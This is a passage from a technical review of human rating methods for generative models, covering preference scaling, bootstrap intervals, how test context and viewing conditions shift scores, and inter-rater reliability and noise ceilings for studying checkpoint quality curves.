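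The dot experiment is consistent with this. With the button, the estimated JND rose from 25.2 extra dots to 27.1, so the same number of extra dots counted as a smaller difference. The button may well make answers less noisy, but it also changes the scale. A study should therefore use one format for all checkpoints, and nobody should directly compare JODs from tests with different formats. If a study allows ties, it should report how many there were, which helps distinguish pictures that look alike from pictures the panel disagrees about.

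### Preferences that run in a circle

A single scale requires preferences to be consistent. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C by a larger margin than either. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the exact rule for the Bradley-Terry model, in which any two preference rates determine the third. If A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time each, A should beat C 69% of the time.

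Real preferences can violate this rule when items differ in several ways. Checkpoint A might have fewer defects than B, B might match the prompt better than C, and C might have more attractive colours than A. If raters notice a different trait in each pair, each checkpoint could win one comparison by 60% to 40%. A fitted scale would then give all three the same score, and the curve would be flat even though raters had clear preferences.

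Circles also arise by chance. If three checkpoints are equally good and each comparison is a coin toss, the majorities form a circle a quarter of the time. A goodness-of-fit test therefore compares the votes for each pair with the votes that the fitted scale predicts. In the 60–40 example, the scale predicts an even split for every pair. Deviations this large would occur by chance in about one in 2,000 studies with 100 votes per pair, but in about a quarter of studies with ten votes per pair.

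*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests of this kind for comparisons that record how much better one item is than the other. The simulations used 30 items with a few circular preferences and ten comparisons per pair. The classical method of counting circles detected the problem in 8% of runs, while the new test detected it in 82%. The new test also found significant violations in all nine seasons of professional basketball results examined.

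They also proved that no such test can work if the comparisons form a chain, as the four in the invented example above do. Each comparison in a chain determines exactly one step of the curve, so the curve fits perfectly whatever the votes are. Researchers who compare neighbouring checkpoints should therefore add a few comparisons that close a loop, such as checkpoint 1 against checkpoint 3.

If the test shows a poor fit, collecting more votes on the same question won't help. Researchers can ask about each quality separately and draw a curve for each, or publish the preference rates for the pairs instead of a single scale.

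### Confidence intervals by resampling

Each JOD value depends on votes from several pairs, so there is no simple formula for its uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate it by bootstrapping, which imitates repeating the study with other raters:

1. Draw a new panel of the same size at random from the original raters. Some people will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers of each selected person together, and calculate the scale again.
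3. Repeat this at least 500 times.
4. For each checkpoint, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing whole people rather than single votes matters because one person's answers tend to be similar. Chahine, Calarasanu and colleagues used this method in *An Image Quality Assessment Dataset for Portraits* (2023) for smartphone portraits judged by more than 30 experts.

The resulting interval reflects only how much the result could vary with different raters. A study of checkpoints usually makes a claim about prompts in general, so it should also draw a new set of prompts in each round. Otherwise, a study with thousands of votes on five prompts could report a very narrow interval but get a different result with five other prompts.

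Two checkpoints can differ significantly in quality even when their intervals overlap. Both values depend on the same link to the original generator, so an error in that link moves them up or down together. In an example from Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, two items have variances of 0.431 and 0.683 and a covariance of 0.486. The variance of their difference is 0.431 + 0.683 − 2 × 0.486 = 0.142, so a difference of about 0.74 JOD would be significant. Ignoring the covariance would raise that threshold to 2.1 JOD. With bootstrapping, researchers can calculate the difference between the two checkpoints in every round and take the interval of those differences.

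In the simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, bootstrapped intervals had the right width on average, but with few raters a single interval could be much too wide or too narrow. The bootstrap works especially poorly for unanimous pairs. If all 30 raters prefer B, every resampled panel unanimously prefers B too, so the bootstrap doesn't account for the possibility that a 31st rater might have chosen A.

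## How the test setting changes the score

A quality curve is based on votes that particular people cast in a particular setting. Changing the other items they see, the question they answer or the screen they use can shift the scores enough to create or hide a turning point.

### Re-testing only the best systems

Raters tend to use the whole rating scale however good or bad the items are, which is called range-equalizing bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured its effect on speech ratings in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started with an earlier test in which listeners rated 187 sources of speech from 1 to 5. Most were speech synthesizers and voice converters from more than a decade of research, and a few were recordings of real people. They ranked these sources by their original scores and ran four new tests, with only the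 top 93, 46, 23 and 11. Each listener took part in only one new test.

Listeners who heard only the top 11 systems gave many scores of 1, though nobody had given those systems a 1 in the original test. The lowest-ranked of the 11 scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally, and the largest drop in each of the other new tests was between 0.89 and 1.11 points. The largest rise was 0.15 points.

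| Systems in the test | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation of the top 11 with the original test |
|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 2 | – |
| 93 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 25 | 0.31 |

When listeners don't need the low grades for terrible speech, they can use them to express small differences between good systems, so more of the 55 possible pairs become distinguishable. Although the correlation was only 0.31, the two pairs that had differed significantly in the original test kept their order. The only systems that changed places were ones that hadn't differed significantly in that test.

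Some of the drop in scores would have happened without any bias, because some systems chosen for their high scores had scored high partly by chance. But each original score averaged 304 ratings, so if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the random error is about 0.06 points, far too little to explain a drop of 1.28. The listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave high grades more often than low ones.

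Cooper and Yamagishi remark that the speech synthesizer Tacotron 2 "appears to have gotten worse over the years". Its reported MOS was 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They warn that this comparison isn't valid, because the studies had different listeners, sentences, training data and rating scales. Still, one would expect this decline if researchers kept comparing Tacotron 2 with better and better systems.

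### Why anchors don't solve the problem

Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, showed that the deliberately degraded anchors meant to keep the scale steady in a MUSHRA test don't do so reliably. Listeners rated 11 versions of a jazz-rock recording, most of them with some of the high frequencies removed. Everyone heard the same best and worst versions, but some people got mostly good versions in between and others got mostly bad ones.

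One version, a standard MUSHRA anchor without frequencies above 7 kHz, appeared in both sets. Its average score was 27.3 points lower, on a 100-point scale, in the set where most of the other versions were good. Listeners tend to spread their ratings evenly over the scale, so a mediocre item scores lower among good items and higher among bad ones. The effect is strongest in the middle of the scale and weakest at the ends.

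The listeners in this experiment had no experience with such tests. Two earlier studies with experienced listeners found effects of up to 22 and 17 points, so experience may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. In a later experiment with more than 120 inexperienced listeners, Balyka and Zielinski found that the spacing of the items distorted the scale more than its verbal labels did.

Even the word "anchor" can change the ratings. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (Dick, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), two groups of eight students had almost identical training, but the instructor used the word "anchor" with only one group. That group rated the anchors over 10 points lower when they appeared with other kinds of distortion than when they appeared among similar low-pass versions. The other group rated them about the same either way. The groups were small, but a researcher loses nothing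 by leaving the word out of the instructions.

### Order, wording and the choice of panel

Ratings also depend on what people have just heard. Clark, Silen and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, asked people how appropriate a synthetic sentence sounded as the continuation of a news story. The same sentences scored considerably lower after a sentence of real speech than after a synthetic one. The raters were asked to judge how well two sentences fitted together, so the preceding item would probably matter less in a randomly ordered test. But a study that always showed a checkpoint's picture after a real photograph could put that checkpoint at a disadvantage.

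The wording of the question can change the ranking of systems. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) collected ratings of the same recordings from three speech synthesizers under four sets of instructions.

| Instructions | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate naturalness, with one-word grades | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 |
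| Rate naturalness, with a description of each grade | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 |
| Rate the level of distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 |
| Rate naturalness, paying attention to fluency, intonation, distortion and noise | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 |

Each version had only nine raters, none of whom took part in another version, so the smaller changes may come from differences between the raters rather than the wording. The change for VITS is harder to explain that way. It led by 0.78 points when people judged distortion but came last, by a very small margin, when they considered several aspects of naturalness. Its speech may have been clean but not very natural, in which case both scores are right because they measure different qualities.

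Chiang and colleagues also found large differences between panels. Tacotron 2 averaged 3.73 with American workers on Mechanical Turk, 2.87 with British workers on the same platform, and 3.02 with Americans on another platform, Prolific. Scores can differ even in careful laboratory tests. For *ODAQ* (Torcoli, Wu and colleagues, 2024), experts in Germany and the United States took the same MUSHRA test with the same software and headphones. The American laboratory's scores for the anchors were about 6 to 12 points higher, possibly because the two groups understood the quality labels differently. Researchers who sent early checkpoints to one laboratory and late ones to the other could mistake this difference for a change in quality.

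### Viewing distance and brightness

The most detailed evidence on viewing conditions comes from *Streaming across viewing conditions*, a study by researchers at the University of Cambridge and Netflix. Thirty people watched pairs of processed videos on two 55-inch televisions and chose the one closer to the original. The videos had lost quality through compression, reduced resolution or both. Each television stood 1.1 or 2.2 metres away. In some sessions one was near and the other far, so people compared quality across distances directly.

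The team also dimmed the videos by a factor of 8 in half the trials. They didn't ask anyone to compare a bright screen with a dim one, because people in a pilot test had favoured the brighter screen. The original video, with its fixed score of 10 JOD, linked the two brightness levels.

Flaws were less visible from farther away and on the dimmer screen. For heavily compressed videos at reduced resolution, quality differed by about 2 JOD between the conditions where flaws were most and least visible, which implies that viewers would choose the better-looking one more than 91% of the time. This percentage is inferred from the scale, because no viewer directly compared two conditions that differed in both distance and brightness. On a dim, distant screen, viewers couldn't see moderate compression of a full-resolution video. One animated clip needed 24 megabits per second to reach a given quality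 on a bright screen nearby, but only 3 on a dim screen farther away.

Averaged over all videos, the effects were smaller. Distance accounted for about 10% of the variance in scores (an effect size of 0.101) and brightness for about 1.5% (0.015). The test may understate the effect of brightness, because the brightest details were only slightly dimmer in the dimmed videos than in the others (600 against 700 candelas per square metre).

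The team then tested 35 automatic metrics against these judgements. Most predicted people's scores significantly better when the researchers shrank the frames to imitate the greater distance. Adjusting for brightness made no significant difference for most metrics. Without an adjustment for distance, many metrics give a video the same score at either distance, so they can't reveal that a flaw matters only to people sitting close to the screen.

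An older study, *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests* (Pinson, Janowski and colleagues, 2012), found much smaller effects. People in four countries rated the same 60 video clips in ten settings, including laboratories, cafeterias and a patio. The average ratings from any two settings correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, so the clips kept nearly the same order everywhere. The absolute scores were less stable. People who used a tablet in a French cafeteria gave ratings 0.47 points higher, on average, than people in a French laboratory.

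This is good evidence that a human test doesn't need a perfect room, but the high correlations depend on the choice of clips. Their quality ranged from terrible to excellent, and Pinson and colleagues show that the correlations fall when the range is narrower. The clips were also only 640 by 480 pixels, while the Cambridge and Netflix study used mostly 4K video, which has far more fine detail to lose at a distance. Neighbouring checkpoints of a modern generator are likely to differ only slightly, often in fine detail, so their ranking may be much less stable across settings.

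### False and hidden turning points

A study of overoptimization is most at risk when different sessions contain different checkpoints. Suppose a rating is the average of an item's true quality and its relative position in the session, where the worst item is 1 and the best is 5. One session contains the original generator and the first two checkpoints, and another contains the three later checkpoints.

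| Version | True quality | Score in two separate sessions | Score in one joint session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Checkpoint 5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With separate sessions, the fall after checkpoint 2 shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.2, which a small panel would probably miss. Checkpoint 4 also appears better than the original generator when it is actually worse. The joint session exaggerates some differences but keeps the six versions in the right order.

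Separate sessions can also make quality appear to fall when it hasn't. If the true quality of the last three checkpoints had been 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, checkpoint 3 would have been the worst item in its session and scored about 2.5. The curve would then drop by almost two points just after checkpoint 2, even though the generator was still improving.

Viewing conditions can change the point at which quality starts to fall, even when raters judge all checkpoints in the same session. Suppose better prompt matching raises the quality of three successive checkpoints by 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 JOD over the original generator, but fine-grained artifacts lower it by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 JOD on a large monitor. The net gains are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 JOD, so quality peaks at the second checkpoint. If the artifacts lower quality only a quarter as much on a phone, the net gains are about 0.58, 0.93 and 1.00 JOD, and quality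 is still rising at the third checkpoint.

Some failures, such as oversaturated colours and identical faces, are easy to see even on a phone, so a run that fails in those ways may have much the same turning point on both devices. The television study doesn't show how large the difference would be for phones, since its results apply to large screens in dark rooms and to flaws in fine detail.

### Is context a nuisance or part of quality?

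One approach is to treat every effect of the setting as an error to remove. Pinson and colleagues describe ITU's standards as designed to measure quality in isolation, as if the screen had no influence. This makes results easier to repeat and compare. But calling an effect of context a "bias" implies that the item has a true quality that the rating departs from. Zieliński doubts that a true value of sound quality exists or that anyone can measure it, and notes that methods for reducing bias often only make tests more repeatable.

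The other view is that quality always depends on the intended use. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that language learners help evaluate speech synthesizers meant for them. The low ratings that synthetic sentences get after real speech can also be useful for judging some uses. If a broadcaster wants to replace one sentence in a recorded interview, a mismatch with the sentences around it is a real flaw.

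Both views are reasonable, but they apply to different parts of the setting. Users of image generators do look at pictures on phones, so the effect of a phone screen is part of the quality they experience. They never see a picture alongside pictures from nine other checkpoints of the same training run, so researchers should try to remove the effect of those other pictures.

Expectations are harder to classify. If listeners now rate Tacotron 2 lower because they are used to better voices, the lower score may accurately describe what they think today. But a study of overoptimization mainly needs the difference in scores between checkpoints of one run. If the same people judge all the checkpoints during the same period, their expectations affect every checkpoint, and the comparison remains fair.

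### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to put all checkpoints in the same session, in random order. If there are too many pictures for one session, researchers can divide the prompts between sessions and include every checkpoint in each. But a collapsed checkpoint widens the range of quality and makes small differences harder to detect, as in the test with all 187 speech systems. To look for finer differences, researchers can run a second test with only the checkpoints near the suspected peak. Its scores don't belong on the same curve as the first test's, but its ranking of those checkpoints is probably more precise.

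When a study needs several sessions over time, it can repeat the same anchor items in each. Two anchors are enough to correct a shift and a stretch of the scale. If they scored *a* and *b* in the first session and *c* and *d* in the second, a score *s* from the second session becomes

adjusted score = *a* + (*s* − *c*) × (*b* − *a*)/(*d* − *c*)

For example, if the anchors scored 20 and 80 in the first session and 30 and 80 in the second, a score of 60 in the second becomes 56. This adjustment can't correct uneven spacing. In Zieliński's experiment, the best version scored nearly the same in both sets, and so did the worst, so the formula would have changed very little and left most of the 27-point discrepancy in the middle of the scale. A study should therefore also repeat some items of medium quality and check whether their scores agree after the adjustment.

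A test that uses anchors can also keep the rest of the context constant. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners rate one speech codec at a time against a fixed reference and a fixed anchor. Two of their experiments, on codecs of medium to high quality, gave results within 3.4 points of a standard MUSHRA test. But the choice of anchor could change which codec scored higher. ESC beat Stablecodec with a low-quality anchor, both in the original test and in a repeat, but lost to it with a better anchor. Lechler and Balić couldn't fully explain the reversal, so it's safest to choose an anchor at the start and never change it.

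The anchor should also have the same kind of flaws as the systems being tested. In a pilot for *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025), people found it harder to rate speech codecs when the anchor had muffled sound instead of coding distortion. For image generators, a picture from a collapsed checkpoint of a similar run would be a better anchor than a blurred photograph. This is hard to arrange if the new run fails in a way nobody has seen before.

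Direct comparison with the starting model avoids most of these problems, because the rater doesn't need a scale and every checkpoint faces the same opponent. But the screen still affects the result, and an irrelevant difference can determine which output the rater prefers. The television viewers in the pilot test favoured the brighter screen, and Cooper and colleagues warn that volume affects how natural speech sounds. Researchers can equalize the loudness of recordings before a test, but they shouldn't automatically do the same with the brightness or colours of pictures, because a change in colour may be the damage they are looking for.

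If all raters use the same monitor at the same distance, the test can detect smaller differences, but the turning point it finds applies only to that setup. Letting raters use their own devices covers more real viewing conditions but requires more raters. Pinson and colleagues estimate that 35 people in a public place give about the same precision as 24 in a laboratory. A study comparing phones with monitors should have the same people judge the checkpoints on both and plot a separate curve for each device, because an average of the two could show a turning point that is wrong for both.

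These choices help readers only if the study reports them. Chiang and colleagues examined 80 papers on speech synthesis and found that none gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the listening test. Fifty-one left out the instructions to the raters. A separate ITU standard, P.800.2 (2016), covers the minimum information that should accompany a MOS. Cooper and colleagues ask for the number of listeners, samples per system and ratings per sample, along with the exact question, the scale and the statistical test. A study of overoptimization should also report which checkpoints appeared together, in what order, and on what screens.

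## Measuring how far raters agree

People give different answers even when they see the same pictures on the same screen and are asked the same question. A panel's average can serve as a gold standard only if enough of the variation in the ratings comes from the pictures rather than from the raters. Researchers measure this in several ways, depending on whether raters chose between categories or graded on a scale.

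### Agreement on categories

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high just because most cases have the same answer. The three annotators of *CodingVBench* (2026) judged whether videos rendered from program code did what the prompt asked, and pairs of annotators agreed in 92% to 96% of cases. But 230 of the 239 videos passed, so someone who passed every video without watching would have matched the final verdict 96% of the time.

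Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters each pass 96% of videos at random, they agree in 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of cases. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is only 0.22. A kappa this low doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless, because with so few failures, a handful of disputed videos determines it. When one answer is rare, a study should also report how often raters agreed on that answer.

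Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels, in which every item gets the same number of ratings but not necessarily from the same people. For *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026), annotators judged the emotions in generated videos. They agreed in 85.7% of cases on whether the intended emotion was present and in 77.9% on its intensity, but Fleiss's kappa was 0.65 for presence and 0.50 for intensity.

Neither kappa accounts for the order of grades, so both treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 the same as one between 4 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more heavily, and the choice of kappa can change the result a lot. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, had four people grade 168 generated pictures from 0 to 2 for how well they showed a described subject. The same grades gave an exact agreement of 57.6%, a Fleiss's kappa of 0.35 and an average weighted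 kappa of 0.53. Kappas from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same version.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures:

α = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item, and the expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings drawn at random from all items. Researchers choose how to measure the difference, for example by squaring the gap between two grades. Alpha also allows for missing ratings, which makes it a good default when each person judges only some of the pictures. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) used alpha for a panel of nine, with at least three people judging each generated picture or video.

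Practice can raise agreement among raters, which makes a panel's average more precise. Before the main work on *RoboJudge* (2026), annotators practiced on generated robot videos in four rounds, each with feedback and a pool of 100 videos. On a scale from 1 to 5, exact agreement rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, and agreement within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%.

### Reliability of grades

For grades on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates reliability, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Let *V* be the variance of the items' true scores and *E* the variance of individual ratings around an item's true score. Then

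ICC for one rater = *V*/(*V* + *E*)

ICC for the mean of *k* raters = *V*/(*V* + *E*/*k*)

The first formula applies if a study will rely on single ratings, and the second if it will use averages.

Researchers also have to decide whether a rater's strictness counts as error. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the four annotators' average grades ranged from 0.82 to 1.26 on the scale from 0 to 2. If everyone rates every checkpoint, such differences cancel out, and researchers can use the "consistency" version of the ICC, which leaves them out of *E*. The "absolute agreement" version, which includes strictness in *E*, is right when different people rate different checkpoints, because a strict rater can then make one checkpoint look worse.

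Like a correlation, an ICC is lower when the items are more alike, even if the error stays the same, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner stress in *The reliability paradox* (2017). Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 grades around an item's true score. If the pictures' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 grade, the mean of 20 raters has a reliability of 0.97. That reliability falls to 0.56 if the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.2 grades, as it might be for pictures from neighbouring checkpoints.

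### More ratings and the noise ceiling

Spearman and Brown each published a rule in 1910 that predicts how reliability grows with the number of ratings. If one rating has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* ratings has

reliability = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, five raters give 1.0/1.8 = 0.56 and 20 raters give 4.0/4.8 = 0.83.

The square root of the reliability is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with these ratings that a perfect predictor could reach. A perfect predictor would give every picture's true score but could not predict the random part of its average rating. In the example, the ceiling is about 0.75 with five raters and 0.91 with 20. A metric that correlates at 0.70 with the average ratings is therefore close to perfect if there are five raters, but has clear room for improvement if there are 20.

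A single rating often has a reliability below 0.2. For *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,669 ratings of how safe people would feel in 494 street scenes. Two raters of the same photograph differed by an average of 1.17 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The team repeatedly split each image's raters into two random halves and found a correlation of 0.356 between the halves' averages. Applying the Spearman-Brown rule with *k* = 2 gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings, an average of 7.4 per image. The team reports a single-rating reliability of 0.138 and a noise ceiling of 0.737, although the square root of 0.525 is 0.725.

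The automatic safety score had a correlation of 0.262 with the ratings, just over a third of the ceiling. A second system, which had done 44% better on a standard benchmark, reached 0.250. Both were so far below the ceiling that noise in the ratings can't be the main reason for the low correlations.

Ratings of generated pictures can be noisier still. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *NON-IDENTIFIABILITY OF EXPLANATIONS FROM MODEL BEHAVIOR IN DEEP NETWORKS*, analysed 25 people's ratings of AI-generated images. Averaged over all 25 people, the ratings had reliabilities of 0.76 for quality, 0.67 for authenticity (how real a picture looked) and 0.69 for the match to the prompt. Working backwards with the Spearman-Brown formula gives reliabilities of about 0.11, 0.07 and 0.08 for a single person's rating. The table shows what these values imply for smaller panels.

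| Ratings | Reliability of one rating | Reliability with 5 raters (ceiling) | Reliability with 20 raters (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.20 | 0.56 (0.75) | 0.83 (0.91) |
| Street safety | 0.138 | 0.44 (0.67) | 0.76 (0.87) |
| AI images, quality | 0.11 | 0.38 (0.62) | 0.71 (0.84) |
| AI images, authenticity | 0.07 | 0.29 (0.53) | 0.62 (0.78) |

The average ratings for quality and authenticity also correlated at 0.84. With reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.67, the correlation could have been at most √(0.76 × 0.67) = 0.71 if the errors were independent. The errors were probably related because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who likes a picture tends to rate it generously on everything. Researchers who want a separate curve for each attribute would do better to have different people rate each one.

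### When some items are noisier than others

The usual ICC formulas assume that all items are equally noisy and have equally many ratings. In practice, a panel may agree that a collapsed picture is terrible but split over one with very strong colours. Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, estimates the noise ceiling without these assumptions:

1. Calculate the variance of the items' average ratings.
2. For each item, divide the variance of its individual ratings by the number of ratings. This estimates the noise in its average.
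3. Take the mean of these noise values over all items and subtract it from the variance in step 1. What remains is the variance of a perfect predictor's scores.
4. Divide the result by the variance in step 1 and take the square root.

Suppose the average ratings have a variance of 0.50, and each picture has five ratings. For half of the pictures, individual ratings have a variance of 0.4, so the noise in the average is 0.4/5 = 0.08. For the other half, the variance is 1.6, so the noise is 0.32. The mean noise is 0.20, and the ceiling is √(0.30/0.50) = 0.77. If the pictures in the second half had 20 ratings each, their noise would also be 0.08. The variance of the averages would fall to 0.38, and the ceiling would rise to √(0.30/0.38) = 0.89. Extra ratings therefore help most on the pictures that raters disagree about most.

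Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each. The square of Rho-Perfect should equal the correlation between the averages of two similar panels that rate the same items. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that two panels had rated, so he tested this prediction by randomly splitting the raters of existing datasets into halves. Using the ratings from only one half, the method correctly predicted the correlation between the halves for one speech dataset (0.80), film ratings (0.73) and music (0.50). For a second speech dataset, it predicted 0.26 and the correlation was 0.30. An ICC overestimated the value for films at 0.90, probably because the number of ratings per film ranged from 5 to 583.

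These results are good evidence for the formula, but both halves of the panel took the same test under the same conditions, so a new panel in another laboratory could agree less well. Some speech studies use a less suitable check, correlating the average ratings from a random half of the raters with those from the full panel. For the second speech dataset this gave 0.72 rather than 0.30, because the full panel's averages include the ratings from that half.

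The ceiling helps to explain why a metric has a poor correlation with human ratings. Cumlin tested DNSMOS Pro, which predicts speech quality, on 2,500 clips with five ratings each:

| Clips | Correlation with ratings | Rho-Perfect | Correlation as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% |
| Limited to a band of frequencies | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% |
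| With bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% |

On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation drops from 0.873 to 0.392. If the metric had still reached 92% of the ceiling, the correlation would have been about 0.64, so roughly half of the drop comes from the ratings and half from the metric. In a study of overoptimization, a metric may similarly correlate well with people's ratings on early checkpoints and badly on late ones. Researchers should check whether the ceiling has also fallen before concluding that training has exploited the metric.

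### Reliable scores with unreliable differences

A panel can be highly reliable across a whole set of pictures and still measure the change between two checkpoints poorly. Suppose people rate pictures from both checkpoints for the same prompts. Some prompts suit both checkpoints and others are hard for both, so the two sets of scores correlate. Let the sets have reliabilities *a* and *b*, a correlation of *c* and equal variances. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the standard formula:

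reliability of the difference = (*a* + *b* − 2*c*)/(2 − 2*c*)

With two reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the difference is (1.8 − 1.6)/(2 − 1.6) = 0.5. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real variation, which the two checkpoints share, but leaves the noise in both scores. Noise therefore makes up half of the variance in the differences, though only a tenth of the variance in each score. Differences can be more reliable when training affects prompts very unevenly, which lowers the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the reliability would be 0.8.

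Reliability can be much lower in real data than in the example. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, average reaction times had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but scores that isolated the change between conditions had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.25.

This is a problem for ranking prompts by how much they got worse, but not necessarily for measuring the average change. Hedge and colleagues point to the Stroop effect, in which people name the colour of a word more slowly if the word spells a different colour. The effect replicated in every attempt in a multi-laboratory project, but such an effect can be a poor way to tell individuals apart because most people show it to a similar degree.

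In the example with a reliability of 0.5, suppose there are 100 prompts and the scores at each checkpoint have a standard deviation of 0.5 grades. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.32, and the 95% interval for the average difference is ±0.06. An average drop of 0.1 grades would be clear, but chance would strongly affect which ten prompts appeared to get worst. *Beyond classical metrics* describes the extreme case, in which every score changes by the same amount. The reliability of the differences is then close to zero or undefined, even with a perfect measure. The main result to report for a turning point is therefore the average difference with its confidence interval. Claims about which kinds of prompt got worse also need the reliability of the differences.

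Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, note that the American standards for educational testing require this kind of reporting whenever people act on a difference between scores. Claims about groups also need the reliability of the group averages. Their data came from 1,517 students in 89 groups at 32 sites. When they compared sites but left the groups or the students out of the calculation, they underestimated the error and got reliabilities that were too high.

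One prompt can produce many different pictures, depending on the random starting point. Even if raters agree perfectly about one picture, another might have been much better or worse, so a study should generate several pictures for each prompt.

### Disagreement that doesn't go away

The formulas so far treat all disagreement as noise. Some of it is random, such as a slip of the mouse or a hesitation between a 3 and a 4, but some reflects a lasting difference in taste, as when one person loves strong colours and would give the same high grade again next week. An ICC from a single round of ratings can't separate the two, but researchers can do so by having the same people rate some pictures again later. If someone departs from the panel's average in the same direction both times, the disagreement is probably stable.

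When disagreement among raters is stable, a larger panel gives a more precise average, but that average may not match any rater's opinion. In this invented example, half of the panel likes the style that training brings out and the other half doesn't. Ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Version | First half | Second half | Average | Standard deviation of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
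| Original | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.00 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.13 |

Half the raters saw a steady improvement and the other half a steady decline, so the average is flat and training seems to have changed nothing. The average would rise to 3.7 by checkpoint 3 if the first group made up 70% of the panel, and fall to 3.1 if it made up 30%. Whether the study finds overoptimization would therefore depend on which raters it recruited.

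A study should therefore publish the spread of the ratings at each checkpoint, along with a separate curve for each group that might differ, such as artists and casual users. It should choose these groups in advance. If researchers instead look for groups in the ratings, they should sort people by their ratings of half the prompts and draw the curves from the other half. Otherwise, chance could produce a "group" that dislikes late checkpoints.

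Comparing subgroups requires many ratings. Parkinson and colleagues found that their safety score correlated at 0.261 with the ratings of participants who identified as women or girls and at 0.138 with those of the other participants, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.087). The second group had given about half as many ratings. If a single rating was equally reliable in both groups, the noise ceiling would have been roughly 0.66 for the first group and 0.54 for the second, which would account for part of the gap.

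A growing spread is a reason to look for such groups, but it doesn't prove that they exist. In *MR-IQA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the recorded variance of ratings in six image-quality datasets. Even with scores on a common scale, the variance was much larger in two of the datasets than in a third. In some datasets it was highest for pictures of middling quality, while in others it hardly changed with quality. They concluded that the recorded variance reflects disagreement between people, but also the test procedure, how the dataset's makers normalized the scores and possibly the difficulty of the content. Using the variance to adjust the training of a quality metric didn't consistently improve the results.

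Using one procedure for all checkpoints removes only some of these causes. On a scale that ends at 5, raters can't disagree much about a picture that averages 4.8, so the spread of ratings can grow just because quality has fallen towards the middle of the scale. Plotting a separate curve for each group of raters can show whether their opinions have really diverged.

### When a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other

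If human raters disagree this much, a model judge needn't match their average perfectly to be as good as one more rater. The study by Xu and colleagues, which compared a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with four human annotators, strongly supports this. The model's weighted kappa with each annotator was between 0.53 and 0.58, while the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.53. The model also correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four annotators, whereas each annotator correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. This comparison slightly favours the model, because an average of four people is less noisy than an average of three, but the advantage is too small to change the conclusion.

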